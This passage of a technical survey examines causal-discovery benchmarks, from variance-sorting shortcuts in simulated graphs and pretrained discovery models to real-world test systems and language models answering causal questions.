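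*On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (2020) introduced one of many successors, GOLEM, which replaces the squared error with a likelihood and penalizes loops instead of strictly banning them. *DAGMA* (2022) reports an average SHD of 38 on simulated graphs of 200 variables, compared with 216 for GOLEM, and a running time about a fifth of GOLEM's.

These scores were better than they should have been. Even on linear Gaussian data with unknown noise variances, NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered nearly the whole graph, including edge directions that should not be identifiable from observational data alone.

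### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found the explanation in the variances. In the chain X → Y → Z, with weights of 1.5 and noise of variance 1, X has variance 1, Y has variance 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and Z has variance 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31. Variance grows along the chain because each step amplifies the variation of the cause and adds new noise, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

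Squared error depends on the same pattern. The table gives the total error per row for each of the three equivalent graphs with its best weights.

| Graph | Raw data | Each variable rescaled to variance 1 | X recorded in units ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z (true) | 3.00 | 1.43 | 102.00 |
| X ← Y → Z | 4.56 | 1.43 | 35.02 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 9.01 | 1.43 | 39.47 |

All the variance of a variable without causes counts as error, so on raw data the best-scoring graph starts from the variable that varies least. Standardization, which rescales every variable to the same variance, removes this difference, and the three graphs tie, as they should under the theory of equivalence classes. In the last column, changing only the unit of X, from centimeters to millimeters, gives the wrong graph the best score.

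Reisach and colleagues call the pattern varsortability and measure it as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5 the variances carry no information about the order. The simulation recipe makes high values almost inevitable because two thirds of the usual weights are larger than 1 in size, and an arrow with such a weight normally makes the effect more variable than the cause even before any noise is added. In the linear simulations, varsortability averaged more than 0.94.

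Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude algorithm, sortnregress, to measure how much this helps. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and keeps the arrows that remain after a sparsity penalty. On simulated graphs with 50 variables and about 100 arrows, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

They then standardized the data. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances had performed excellently before, but now did far worse, and sortnregress fell to the level of a random ordering. In tests with ten variables, the continuous methods also failed to recover the equivalence class, even though standardized data still identify it. Standardizing doesn't affect PC, because rescaling a variable leaves its independences unchanged.

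The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved after standardization, which fits the authors' account of how the optimizers work. Under squared error, an arrow into a high-variance variable removes more error than its reverse, so its weight tends to grow faster, and the ban on loops then eliminates the reverse arrow. The unequal-noise version divides by each variable's remaining variance, so its first steps favor arrows into low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction in these data. The authors conjecture that the first few steps settle most of the directions.

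The shortcut also works on nonlinear simulations. On one set of sparse graphs, sorting the variables by variance and drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one gave an average of 7.7 wrong intervention predictions, compared with 27.9 for a random order. Varsortability also explains the Copenhagen team's success using large regression coefficients in the Causality 4 Climate competition.

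Real data might be varsortable too, and Reisach and colleagues accept that an analyst with good reason to think so should use that. But the reason has to come from knowledge of the system, and it isn't enough that the variables share a unit. For example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimeters, yet the effect may well vary less than the cause. In the immune-cell data, varsortability was 0.57, which is close to uninformative, and most algorithms performed about as well as a random order or an empty graph.

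### What standardization leaves behind

Standardizing the data afterwards is an easy fix that many researchers adopted, but it does not remove every shortcut. It leaves correlations unchanged, and in the example chain the correlation is 0.83 between X and Y and 0.94 between Y and Z. The second correlation is higher because Y varies more than X, while Y and Z each receive the same amount of new noise.

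Reisach and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that this is enough to orient a chain. Their rule is to guess that the arrows point the way the correlations rise. With the usual weights, it was right for 73% of standardized chains with three variables and 97% of those with ten. A method that used only independences would be right half the time.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which assumes that any weights are possible. Suppose the example data came from the reversed chain instead, again with noise of variance 1. A correlation of 0.94 between Z and Y would then require a weight of about 2.7, but the recipe never uses weights above 2. The fork fails for the same reason. Someone who knows the recipe can therefore identify the true graph with certainty, even though the data would otherwise fit all three graphs equally well. Ormaniec and colleagues proved a more general result: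 for certain classes of graphs, knowing roughly how large the weights are reveals some arrow directions even in standardized data. A method that uses this knowledge has learned a fact about the simulator, but the effects in a hospital's records may not lie between 0.5 and 2.

In 2023, Reisach and colleagues turned this leftover pattern into a second sorting algorithm, which ranks the variables in increasing order of R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the others can predict. In the three-variable chain, the values are 0.69, 0.91 and 0.88, so the ranking correctly puts X first but swaps Y and Z. The tendency for R² to rise along the causal order is stronger in larger graphs. They proved that R² approaches 1 along a chain if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive, which holds for the usual range of weights.

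They tested the algorithm on 1,000 standardized simulations with 20 variables each. On Erdős–Rényi graphs where R² closely followed the causal order, it beat PC and did at least as well as a leading greedy search. On scale-free graphs, it nearly always beat both. The immune-cell data also showed the pattern fairly strongly, with an R²-sortability of 0.82, but the pattern was evidently of little use there. The algorithm made 48 wrong intervention predictions, compared with 44 for PC and 53 for an empty graph.

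### Generators designed to remove the patterns

Ormaniec and colleagues proposed standardizing each variable during the simulation, before computing its effects. In the example chain, the program would rescale Y from a variance of 3.25 to 1 before generating Z, so both correlations would be 0.83. They proved that with this method, knowing the range of weights does not help identify the graph beyond its equivalence class, provided the model is linear and its graph has no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Neither sorting algorithm could exploit the new data, but several ordinary discovery algorithms still recovered some of the structure.

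Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, found that with this repair, R² tends to fall along the causal order on denser graphs, so an algorithm could sort variables from highest R² to lowest instead. An earlier generator, which made causes account for half of each variable's variance, produced a reversed pattern as strong as the original one.

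Herman and colleagues argue that a benchmark should have no varsortability, because units are arbitrary, but that some reversed R² pattern is natural in data from any SCM. They propose a generator that also allows any balance between causes and noise, however lopsided. Little real-world evidence is available to test these arguments. The two real time-series data sets they cite, one on river flow and one from a laboratory device with controllable causes, lie at opposite extremes of sortability. Both of Reisach's papers advise reporting how sortable the test data are and including a sorting algorithm among the baselines, which seems sensible until more is known.

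### Models pretrained on simulated worlds

A newer kind of method learns from simulators on purpose, whereas NOTEARS exploited the recipe by accident. Its developers generate many data sets with known graphs and train a neural network to output the graph from the data. Hicham Hallak's winning entry in the ADIA Lab challenge worked in a similar way, but these newer models are meant for data from any source. The trained network is fast because it analyzes a new table without further fitting. In one comparison, the model AVICI took about a tenth of a second per graph once loaded, while NOTEARS took 30 seconds.

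Such a network learns which graphs are likely, given the data, under its training simulator. If correlations rise along the arrows in that simulator's graphs, the network can correctly use this pattern on data from the same simulator. A high test score may therefore mean that the network has learned to weigh causal evidence in general, or that the test data came from a similar simulator. The problem grows over time because anyone can add a published benchmark to the next model's training data, much as exam questions end up in the training text of language models.

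### CausalArena

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, built a benchmark around this problem and released it in September 2026. It contains 1,200 SCMs in three families:

- 1,000 are synthetic, with 10 to 100 unnamed variables and a wide mix of graph types, equations and noise.
- 100 represent everyday operations. In one, wildfire smoke leads to an official alert, people stay indoors, and an air filter changes how much smoke they breathe.
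- 100 contain scientific formulas, such as the conversion of a barometer reading to sea-level pressure, surrounded by realistic instrument errors.

The authors published half of each family and kept the rest for later testing. They compared 18 methods, including a control that puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. The table shows the average directed F1 for nine of the methods on 1,000 rows of purely observational data.

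| Method | Approach | Synthetic | Operations | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | greedy search | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | pretrained | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| PC | independence tests | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | continuous optimization | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
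| DAGMA | continuous optimization | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Control | random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS and DAGMA, which once looked strong, do no better than the control on F1. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the control draws many arrows, which F1 penalizes only lightly. On the synthetic family, NOTEARS has less than half the control's SHD. NOTEARS also assumes linear equations, and many of these worlds are nonlinear. A neural-network version scored 0.35 on the synthetic family, but only 0.22 and 0.19 on the other two.

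The pretrained models range from the best method in the table to one that barely matches the control outside the synthetic family. CauScale scores well above PC on synthetic worlds but below it on operations worlds. Graph size may partly explain this difference. CauScale's developers trained it on graphs with up to hundreds of variables, and it is the only method whose F1 rises with graph size, from 0.35 at 10 variables to 0.48 at 100. The operations and formula worlds have only 16 to 25 variables.

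More data can even lower a model's score. When Li and colleagues increased the number of rows to 10,000, F1 fell from about 0.41 to 0.35 for CauScale and from 0.36 to 0.33 for Arrow, another pretrained model. More rows from the same world contain more evidence about its graph, so a sound inference procedure should not get worse. The scores probably fell because such tables look unlike the ones in training, although the experiment did not test this.

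Experimental data helped some methods, depending on the family of worlds. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 rows with rows from interventions raised F1 on the formula worlds from 0.47 to 0.53 for TabCausal and from 0.47 to 0.52 for GIES, but neither method improved in F1 on the synthetic worlds.

### How much of the score is overlap?

Li and colleagues tried to estimate how much the pretrained models benefited from test data that resembled their training data. They looked up which kinds of graph, equation, noise and starting variable each model's developers had reported using in training. They then compared the model's lead over four search algorithms on synthetic worlds of those kinds with its lead on other kinds.

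FoundCause was about 60% ahead of the search algorithms on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. TabCausal was 22% ahead on unfamiliar kinds, about 4 points less than on familiar ones. AVICI, which was trained on far fewer kinds, was 25% behind on unfamiliar ones. Leads were larger on familiar kinds in 20 of 28 comparisons, but the differences were mostly small, so this sort of overlap between training and test data explains only a little of the scores.

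However, this check is weak. It covers one feature at a time, so a world with unfamiliar noise may still have a familiar graph and equations. It also relies on the developers' descriptions of their training data. Most importantly, the familiar and unfamiliar worlds both come from the synthetic part of CausalArena, so the check cannot detect assumptions that CausalArena's generator shares with the training simulators.

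The methods rank differently on real data, which is a harder test. Li and colleagues used 13 public data sets with published graphs, including measurements of abalone, German weather records and the immune-cell data. On observational data, CDFM led with an F1 of 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34. FoundCause, the clear winner on simulations, scored 0.21. Only seven of the data sets have intervention rows. With those rows included, TabCausal reached 0.46.

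Much of FoundCause's skill seems specific to simulated worlds, though it extends to kinds of simulated world it had not seen. The evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because each method's scores varied widely between data sets and a few tables dominate the averages. The published graphs are also uncertain, since experts drew some and experiments motivated others, but nobody has independently verified them.

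## Real systems whose causes were checked by intervention

Real data, such as the tables Li and colleagues used, make a better test if someone has checked the causal arrows by intervening on the system, or if the system's physics leaves little doubt about what affects what.

If B changes whenever an experimenter changes A, then A affects B, but the effect may run through a third variable. The intervention alone therefore doesn't show whether the causal graph should have an arrow directly from A to B. To show that the effect is direct, the experimenter has to hold the third variable fixed or know from how the system was built that there is no indirect route. Biologists can rarely hold the rest of a cell fixed, and builders know every connection only in fairly small machines.

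### Eleven molecules in immune cells

The immune-cell data on which NOTEARS scored worse than an empty graph come from *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (2005), by Sachs and colleagues. They stimulated human T cells, a type of white blood cell, chemically fixed them after 15 minutes, and measured 11 signaling proteins and lipids in each cell. Two of the nine conditions used only general stimulation, and each of the other seven included a reagent aimed at a particular molecule. Two of these reagents were activators and five were inhibitors, including U0126, which acts on the protein Mek.

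Sachs and colleagues searched for causal graphs that fitted data from about 5,400 cells well, averaged 500 high-scoring ones, and kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them. They compared these arrows with the biological literature. Fifteen matched well-established connections, although one of them pointed the wrong way. The other two had some published support, one from rat heart cells and one from colon cancer cells. Three established connections were missing.

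They also ran a new experiment to test their graph's prediction that suppressing the protein Erk would affect Akt but not PKA, even though Erk and PKA are correlated. When they silenced the gene for one form of Erk, Akt activity fell and PKA activity did not change significantly. This is good evidence that Erk affects Akt, though possibly through unmeasured molecules. The overall result depended on the perturbations. On 1,200 cells without them, the same search found ten links but could not determine the direction of any.

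Later researchers score new methods against this result, but they do not all use the same graph. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the 17-arrow graph that Sachs and colleagues reported, which is a common choice. That graph was inferred by the algorithm in the 2005 paper, so a new method scores well partly by agreeing with it. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) reverses the backward arrow and adds the three missing connections, for a total of 20 arrows.

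These three arrows are the only ones that connect the molecules PLCγ, PIP2 and PIP3 to the other eight, so without them the graph splits into two separate networks. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) identifies this link as the main disagreement about the true graph, and cites an analysis that found any such connections to be weak in the data.

Cells also contain feedback loops, which a DAG cannot represent. Sachs and colleagues suspected that loops made their algorithm miss the three connections. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that the benchmark graph often differs by one or two arrows between studies, probably because the biologists' consensus includes a two-way relationship. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes the arrow from PIP3 to PLCγ to remove a loop.

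The perturbations are also imperfect interventions. U0126 stops Mek from activating Erk, but the instrument measures Mek's own phosphorylation, which the drug does not set to a known value. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists controversies over the data, including doubts about what the reagents act on, unmeasured confounders, and mismatches between the consensus graph and the measurements.

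The data are popular despite all this. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) cites more than a dozen papers that use them, and attributes their popularity to the combination of real measurements, experimental perturbations and an accepted graph. Hardly any other data set has all three, and eleven variables are few enough for almost any algorithm to handle.

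Many of these papers discard the perturbation data and use only 853 observational cells. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this and notes that an empty graph already achieves a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 17. In *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026), eight methods scored between 12 and 18. The best method found 5 of the 17 true arrows and proposed no false ones. Differences of one or two arrows between methods are weak evidence of progress, because researchers disagree about at least that many arrows in the correct graph.

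### Hundreds of genes, suppressed one at a time

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test based on experiments on single cells. (Several unrelated benchmarks have the same name.) The experimenters used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress one gene per cell, then measured the activity of the others. The benchmark covers two human cell lines, with about 163,000 cells from each. It includes interventions on 622 genes in K562, a leukemia line, and on 383 genes in RPE1, a line from the retina. About 11,000 cells per line received no intervention. The benchmark includes only interventions with strong effects, and it reserves a fifth of the cells for scoring.

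Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues scored each proposed graph mainly by two statistics:

- **Mean Wasserstein distance.** For each proposed arrow A → B, this compares the activity of B in cells where A was suppressed with its activity in untouched cells. If the whole distribution shifts by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance is the size of that shift. The score is the average over all proposed arrows, and higher is better.
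- **False omission rate.** This takes random pairs for which the graph contains no directed path from A to B, and gives the share in which suppressing A nevertheless had a statistically significant effect on B. Lower is better, but even a perfect graph would score about 5%, because the test raises that many false alarms.

Neither the mean distance nor the false omission rate can separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose A affects B and B affects C, and lowering either cause by one unit lowers its effect by 0.8. The true graph has a mean distance of 0.80. Adding a false arrow from A to C, where the shift is 0.64, reduces the mean only to 0.75 and leaves the false omission rate unchanged. If each direct effect were 1.2 instead, the false arrow would raise the mean from 1.20 to 1.28. Chevalley and colleagues also compared the graphs with databases of known biological interactions, but these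 cover well-studied genes more thoroughly and mostly do not describe the cell type being studied.

In the 2022 results, interventions did not help a great deal, though in theory they should. GIES, a greedy search that uses interventions, did no better than GES, its observational counterpart. GRNBoost, which only predicts each gene from the others, ranked first on K562 and second on RPE1. Sortnregress, a crude algorithm that Reisach and colleagues wrote to expose varsortability, ranked third on K562 and first on RPE1.

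Most of the methods could not handle the full set of genes, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller subsets and merged the results. Any gene outside a subset could then act as a hidden confounder, and many of the methods assume there are none. The results therefore do not show that interventions carry little information about genes.

*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week competition that the organizers ran in 2023 to make better use of the interventions. The entries improved the scores considerably. The table shows results for K562.

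| Method | Uses interventions | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 pairs | yes | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| BetterBoost | yes | 0.447 | 0.165 |
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 pairs | yes | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| SparseRC | yes | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| DCDI-G | yes | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| Sortnregress | no | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.133 | 0.126 |

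So methods that use interventions can now beat those that don't, but the top method, Mean Difference, does very little causal discovery. For each pair of genes A and B, it calculates how much the average activity of B changes when A is suppressed, then lists the pairs with the largest changes. The scoring rule uses almost the same calculation on different cells, so the method's high score is unsurprising.

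Mean Difference cannot estimate the effects of a gene that nobody has suppressed, and the organizers warn that many of the causal links it reports are probably indirect. SparseRC fits a single causal graph to all the genes, using the NOTEARS condition to exclude loops. When entrants' methods received only a quarter of the interventions, SparseRC rose from sixth place to second on K562 and to joint second on RPE1, though Mean Difference still came first on both. Researchers can also predict the outcomes of missing experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding such predictions to the data lowered the false omission rate of the challenge's leading methods.

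A newer comparison, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026), used a different CRISPR experiment, on melanoma cells, as well as simulated data. In simulated networks of ten genes, the pretrained model AVICI scored 0.92 and the neural method DCDI 0.90 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, ahead of 0.80 for Mean Difference. AVICI and DCDI lost this lead when the simulation included realistic measurement noise. On the real cells, Mean Difference scored highest, and many other methods scored close to random guessing. Mean Difference also agreed best with published sets of related genes, though the agreement was weak. This second test is fairer because it doesn't reuse the perturbation effects.

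Sprengel and Velten also compared the proposed graphs with one another, which doesn't require knowing the true network. On all 221 genes, the two most similar graphs shared only 4.8% of their combined arrows. Two graphs that each contained most of the true network and few false arrows would overlap far more, so at most one of the methods can have come close to the true network.

### Two machines with known wiring

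Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, avoided the uncertainty of biology by building two computer-controlled devices. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch, several barometers, a speaker and a microphone, and provides 32 variables. The light tunnel has a colored light source, two rotating polarizers and several light sensors, and provides 41 variables plus camera images. A computer can set most of the variables directly, including settings such as a sensor's precision, and can collect millions of measurements a day.

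The designers drew a causal graph for each device from physics, component specifications and purpose-built experiments, then checked the arrows with randomized interventions. The graphs are still incomplete. They may omit effects too weak to detect, and the weather outside is a confounder that changes all the barometer readings together.

Gamella and colleagues tried three discovery algorithms, including GES and UT-IGSP. They ran GES on observational data from the light tunnel and UT-IGSP on interventional data that did not identify which variables had been changed. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source's color settings on the sensors, but had trouble with the polarizers and with some small additional LEDs, whose light is noticeable only when the main beam is dim or blocked.

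The polarizers have an obvious physical effect on brightness that can be hard to see in data. The light that passes through both is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, so it is brightest when they are aligned and fully blocked when they are at right angles. If both angles vary at random over a full turn, the average brightness for any given value of either angle is half its maximum. Brightness is then statistically independent of each angle separately, although the two together determine it. This violates faithfulness, and PC would delete both links in its first round of tests.

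The third algorithm, PCMCI+, analyzes time series. On the wind tunnel data, it missed most of the arrows and did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data. An unrealistic simulator can't explain the result, because the measurements came from a physical system.

The most direct comparison between simulated and real data comes from a test of equation discovery, in which Gamella and colleagues used a program to try to recover the polarizer formula. On simulated readings with added Gaussian noise, the program returned the correct formula in every run. On real readings, it returned different formulas depending on its random starting point, and all of them fitted about equally well. The underlying law was the same in both cases, so the different results came from something in the real measurements that the simulation had left out.

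Experiments with the light tunnel also support the reasoning behind the 2008 prediction contest. A regression that predicted a light reading only from its direct causes had the most stable accuracy when the experimenters changed other settings. Regressions with additional variables were more accurate under the original conditions but did worse once an intervention affected those variables.

Success on these devices would be weaker evidence about a method than failure, as Gamella and colleagues acknowledge. They call the chambers a sanity check, because a system has to be fairly small and simple for anyone to be sure of its graph. Collecting more data from the wind tunnel would not help, because it would still test a method on only one graph.

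### Rivers

*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) provides time series from a system with many more variables and a reliable direction of cause. Water that passes an upstream station later reaches the stations below it, so a river map is close to a causal graph. The researchers collected flow measurements taken every 15 minutes over five years at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They built the graphs from official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every arrow by hand. Rain is a natural confounder, because one storm can raise many rivers at once.

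The full graphs are too large for existing methods, so the benchmark samples small networks from them. On networks of five connected stations, a simple linear forecasting method had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for PCMCI, the predecessor of the algorithm that failed in the wind tunnel. Drawing an arrow from the smaller river to the larger one, without any causal analysis, scored 0.75. All these figures are somewhat inflated because Stein and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each method's best settings.

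The size rule resembles varsortability, but here it has a physical justification, since rivers normally gain water as they flow downstream. After further training on Bavarian rivers, a pretrained neural network improved on every type of eastern German river network and beat the best of the other methods on half of those types. It may have learned that rivers grow downstream, which is useful in hydrology but doesn't help with genes. The benchmark can supply more than 7,500 five-station networks, but many overlap and all follow the same rules of hydrology, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

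## Language models asked about known causes and effects

Anyone who knows the geography of Bavaria could draw part of the CausalRivers graph without any flow measurements. Large language models can answer causal questions in the same way on almost any subject, because somebody has usually written about it. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the names of the two variables in each Tübingen pair but none of the measurements. GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for 97% of the pairs, compared with 82% for one of the better statistical methods.

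### Prompts for pairs and for whole graphs

*Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Wan, Lu and colleagues, gives an example of the simple prompts used, in which the model chooses whether it is more likely that lung cancer causes cigarette smoking or that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers.

To build a whole graph, Kıcıman and colleagues asked about each pair of variables in turn, which means 66 pairs for 12 variables and 4,950 for 100. A question such as "Does A cause C?" also doesn't separate direct from indirect causes, just as an experiment on A alone doesn't. For a chain of five variables, correct answers to every such question would produce ten arrows where the true graph has four, giving a directed F1 of 0.57.

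Later methods use fewer questions. In one, researchers ask the model which variables have no causes in the list, then what each of those affects, and so on, checking for loops along the way. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín-Diz, 2025) compared prompting methods on 35 graphs from public repositories and academic papers. Methods that used few questions did better than exhaustive ones, particularly if they showed the model the whole graph, and every method did worse on larger graphs. A model may have seen any of these graphs in training, a problem known as contamination, so the benchmark includes an analysis of it.

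Kıcıman and colleagues had also tested for contamination. When they gave GPT-4 part of a data table from the Tübingen collection, it filled in 61% of the rest, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). The collection was therefore very probably in GPT-4's training text. However, GPT-4 could have learned the answers from other text, such as an encyclopedia entry stating that air gets colder with altitude. It would be recalling the answer in either case, but knowledge from the encyclopedia would also help with questions outside the benchmark.

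### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, took up an apparent conflict with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Passive records generally leave the effects of interventions undetermined, and a language model learns from a passive record of text, yet it answers some questions about interventions correctly. They explain this as follows:

1. The training text contains statements of causal facts, which people worked out from experiments or measurements.
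2. A model that learns to predict text picks up correlations between causal questions and these statements.
3. It can therefore give a correct causal answer by repeating what it read, without inferring anything from evidence about the variables.

Zečević and colleagues use the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth plausibly explains. A reader can learn from a text describing the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates, because the graph has no arrow from chocolate to laureates. A table of the two quantities is not enough to tell. Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such text a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose ordinary output contains the answers to interventional questions about another SCM.

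The argument so far shows only that a language model's correct causal answer may be recall. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that it always is. To prove this, they would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that repeating them minimizes the model's training error. They consider both practically infeasible, so they tested how well models answer causal questions.

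The researchers asked GPT-3, OPT (from Meta) and Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) about every possible arrow in six small graphs, using five wordings, and later added GPT-4. The results were mixed, and GPT-3's graphs changed noticeably with the wording. But the scoring was harsh, because three of the wordings ask only whether two variables are causally related. A correct "yes" in both orders therefore produces arrows in both directions, which counts as an error. For altitude and temperature, Luminous had an average structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.80, the same scores it would get by answering every question correctly.

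In another experiment, they built a program that could only repeat stored labels. They took cause-and-effect statements from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and added a reversed copy of each. For every possible arrow, the program found the most similar stored statement and copied its label. By SHD, this lookup did better than questioning GPT-3 on two of the six graphs and worse on four. This does not establish that GPT-3 worked the same way.

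The conjecture does not easily explain GPT-4's answers to questions about invented words. Zečević and colleagues also asked about chains of causes among made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, although it could not have learned what a Wahrg causes from its training text. It may have learned from text that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But if applying a learned rule to new cases counts as parroting, then so does the reasoning of people who learned the rule in a logic course. The questions were easy, because the prompts stated the individual links.

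Zečević and colleagues also dismiss high scores on the Tübingen pairs because some of the labels are doubtful, such as the one for week of measurement and protein content of cows' milk. But doubtful labels cannot explain why GPT-4 agreed with nearly all of the labels. GPT-4 had either been trained on the answers or learned to make much the same judgments as the people who wrote them.

### How often the training text states a cause

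Because nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training text, Feng and colleagues studied OLMo and BLOOM, two smaller models with public training text and about seven billion parameters each. In OLMo's text, they found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relations they checked in the two models' training text, correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. This supports the premise that the text contains causal facts, and shows that it also contains some false causal claims.

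They then grouped causal relations by how often they occur in the text. OLMo did better on the more frequent ones, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between frequency and F1 on whole-graph tasks. Frequency may not be the cause of the better scores, because people write more about obvious and undisputed causes, which might be easier to infer even for a model that had not been trained on text about them.

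Feng and colleagues dealt with this by changing the training text themselves. They invented 100 causal relations between nonexistent things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a set of ordinary documents. They then trained OLMo further on these documents, and its accuracy on the invented relations rose with each increase in repetitions. In another version, they included every correct statement 1,000 times and added up to 1,000 statements of its reverse or negation, and OLMo affirmed the correct relation less often.

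The invented relations had no other source, so OLMo must have recalled them. The experiment does not show how many answers about real variables also come from recall, or whether larger models depend as much on repetition. In the published version, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the models recognize frequent relations well but have limited ability to generalize to new or rare ones.

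### Questions from fresh news

Another way to limit recall is to ask about events after a model's training ended. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024, a test based on BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The four models they tested had training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the multiple-choice questions and answers from the articles. The hard version adds invented cause-effect pairs as wrong options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with three older tests for comparison.

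| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94 | 78 | 86 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 81 | 90 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | 86 | 93 | 76 | 69 |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the freshness of the news and conclude that the models retrieve causal knowledge but cannot derive new causal knowledge. The comparison doesn't isolate freshness. The easy and hard questions come from the same articles, so something else must explain why Claude 3 Opus scored seven points lower on the hard ones. The questions also include background from the articles, so they partly test reading comprehension. If GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong reference answer, a better model loses points for disagreeing with it.

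Chi and colleagues also checked whether CausalProbe was new to the models, using a method that looks at the words a model finds least predictable in a text. An unfamiliar text should contain more words that are hard to predict. Both versions of CausalProbe were more predictable for Llama 3 than the three older tests were. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that CausalProbe was fresher, but it suggests the opposite. The publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were not in the models' training data, though that data may well have covered similar events.

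*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, January 2026) tests only reading. Thirteen open models had to decide whether a passage contains a causal link and, if so, extract the phrases that state the cause and the effect. The best average score was 49.6% for detecting links and 47.1% for extracting the phrases. Under the strict labeling rules, ambiguous cases count as non-causal, and so does "scientists believe X causes Y", because it reports a claim.

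These low scores are weak evidence about causal understanding. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the best model at detecting links but scored only 2.5% on extraction. Several others scored below 5% on detection, although random guessing should score about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Scores this low probably mean that the models answered in a form the scoring could not use. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

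### New graphs drawn by experts

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether language models had already seen the standard graphs in BNLearn, a public repository, during training. Given only the name of a data set, a language model listed the variables of three well-known graphs without error. Causal reasoning cannot produce a list of variables from a name like "Alarm", so the model must have memorized the list. Drawing the correct arrows between given variables is weaker evidence of memorization, because some arrows, such as the one from smoking to lung cancer, are common knowledge.

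Srivastava and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks from scientific studies published after a model's training. They collected four causal graphs made by experts. Two describe COVID-19, one describes Alzheimer's disease, and one describes bus delays in Sweden. When given only the graphs' names, the model listed none of their variables. Where the original data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues simulated data from the expert graph for the statistical methods. The table shows directed F1 for nonlinear data.

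| Graph | Variables | Language model alone | Best statistical method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
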